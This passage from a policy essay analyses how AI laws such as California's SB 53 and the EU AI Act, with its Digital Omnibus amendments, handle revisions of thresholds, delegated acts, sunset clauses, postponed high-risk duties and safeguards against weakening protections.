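There is a good argument for accepting that delay. The definition determines who must comply and who faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Changing it means weighing safety against cost and competition. That tradeoff can't be settled by measurement, and voters can remove legislators who judge it badly. The Attorney General is also elected but enforces SB 53 in court, so under the earlier drafts the same official could have decided whom the law covered and then sued them.

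This argument is much stronger for deciding a law's purpose than for choosing a number that serves it. Suppose legislators have decided that the law should cover any model able to help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. How much computation such a model needs is a technical question, and the answer may change every year. But legislators would have to state their aim clearly. SB 53's aim is ambiguous, so letting an official move its threshold would also have handed over part of the political decision.

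#### Delegated acts

The EU's legislators wrote the purpose and the limits into the AI Act and let the Commission change selected details by delegated act, so that not every correction needs a new law. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

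A delegated act can normally take effect three to six months after the Commission adopts it. The Omnibus took more than eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators treated it as urgent. This comparison slightly favours delegated acts, because it leaves out the time the Commission needs to consult experts and draft the text before adoption.

The Commission's power to act quickly doesn't help if the Commission never uses it. A better clause would combine that power with a deadline like California's. Within six months of a finding that a technical assumption has failed, the responsible body would have to either change the number, within limits set by legislators, or publish its reasons for keeping it.

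#### A duty to reply

The easiest way to improve on a purely advisory review is to require the body that receives it to reply, because that body still makes the decision. The European Parliament left most of the Commission's reviews of EU laws unanswered for at least six months, and nobody can tell whether it disagreed with them, agreed but had other priorities, or never read them.

The Omnibus contains a limited example of a duty to respond, though it concerns enforcement. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter. Within four months, the AI Office must tell the authority that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. A legislature could require the same kind of reply to a review's findings and make the replies public. To prevent empty answers, it could require the responding body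 to address the evidence and state what new evidence would change its decision.

#### Letting a rule lapse

A sunset clause puts the most pressure on legislators to decide, because supporters of a rule need a majority to keep it, while opponents only have to delay. Normally, the people who want to change a rule are the ones who need a majority.

Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. If SB 53 had a sunset clause, it would face the same risk at every renewal, and its supporters might have to accept weaker provisions in return for votes. Sunset clauses make more sense for exemptions, delays and emergency powers, because the ordinary protections return if legislators fail to act.

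Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission's delegated powers renew by default. The Commission must report on its use of most of them around November 2028, about nine months before the first period ends. If it still hasn't used a power that might have corrected an outdated threshold, that report would be a natural occasion to ask why.

### When reopening a law weakens it

Supporters of a rule sometimes oppose reviewing it because they fear that opponents will use the review to weaken it. The Digital Omnibus is the best test of that fear in AI law so far. It postponed the high-risk duties and softened other rules. For example, companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient.

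The Commission proposed the Omnibus six months before it published the scheduled review, and the review didn't cover the dates, so it didn't cause the delay. The danger came from opening the law to amendment, which legislators can do at any time. Amending it also let them ban nudification apps and give the AI Office stronger powers, so supporters of strict rules would have lost something too if the law had not been amended at all.

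#### The reasons for the delay

The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply on time, and legislators adopted its reasons in the final text. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing whether systems meet the requirements were all late. Starting on the original date would have raised costs significantly and risked the rules not being applied effectively.

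Some of this is persuasive. A manufacturer that needs an outside body to certify its product can't comply if no such body is ready. Unclear duties also tend to favor large companies, which can afford lawyers to interpret them. And a law is hard to enforce against deliberate violators when most companies break it on its first day through no fault of their own.

#### The case against it

None of these reasons concerns the risk to people. The recitals, which explain the regulation, contain no claim that AI used in hiring, policing or credit decisions had become safer since 2024. The recital on the delay addresses the cost to companies of keeping the original date, but it includes no estimate of how much harm the postponed duties would have prevented.

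The reasons are also largely failures by public authorities and standards bodies. If being late gets them more time, they have less reason to finish on schedule next time. The regulation partly reflects this concern, since it calls for the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays. But it sets no consequence if the Commission fails to do so.

The postponement will have effects after it ends, because under Article 111 the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model for years without meeting those duties. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. By moving the starting date for Annex III systems, legislators gave companies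 another 16 months to bring exempt products to market.

Legislators could have postponed only the high-risk requirements that depended on missing standards. They took a narrower approach to the duty to mark AI-generated content, giving only existing products extra time, and only four months. A partial delay of the high-risk rules would have been more complicated, and companies might have struggled to separate duties that refer to one another. Still, the published reasons don't explain why every high-risk requirement had to wait.

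The delay was probably justified for duties that companies had no practical way to meet, but the case for postponing all of them is much weaker. The exemption for products already on the market is hardest to defend, because it turns a temporary problem with standards into a lasting gap in protection.

#### Safeguards

Publishing reasons is useful even when it doesn't change the outcome. Because legislators explained the delay, anyone can see that they were waiting for standards and check in 2027 whether those standards have arrived. A stricter duty would require legislators to estimate the harm from relaxing a rule as well as the savings, and to disclose who asked for the change.

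Another safeguard is a bar on lowering protection, such as the one in the Omnibus. The Commission may limit certain AI Act duties for products such as medical devices if other EU rules already give equivalent or better protection, but only if this doesn't reduce the Act's overall level of protection. This lets it remove duplicate paperwork. The bar works best when officials can compare two specific requirements. "Overall" protection is harder to measure, and a gain for one group could hide a loss for another.

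Such a bar limits officials more than legislators, who can amend the bar itself. The bar did not apply to the delay. The recitals describe the aim as easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection" that the AI Act seeks. That may be true of what the duties require, but someone a hiring system wrongly rejects in early 2027 has less protection than under the original timetable.

An absolute bar on loosening rules would also do harm. Some rules turn out to be useless or harmful, like the American rule on mechanical presses that prevented companies from legally using a safety technology. If reviewers could only tighten rules, companies would fight every new one harder, knowing they could never get rid of it. It is better to require equally good evidence for loosening a rule and for tightening it, and to make any relaxation expire unless legislators renew it. The Omnibus partly follows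 this model because its delays end on fixed dates, though legislators have now shown they are willing to move such dates within a week of the deadline.

Company frameworks need a different safeguard because a company doesn't have to persuade anyone before it changes its own rules. California lets it publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days afterward. A legislature could require notice before a company weakens a commitment but let it tighten one immediately. Embedded evaluators could then publish an opinion on the change before it took effect. Companies and officials would sometimes disagree about which changes weaken a commitment, and an emergency might justify an exception, but the company would have to defend its decision while others could still influence it.
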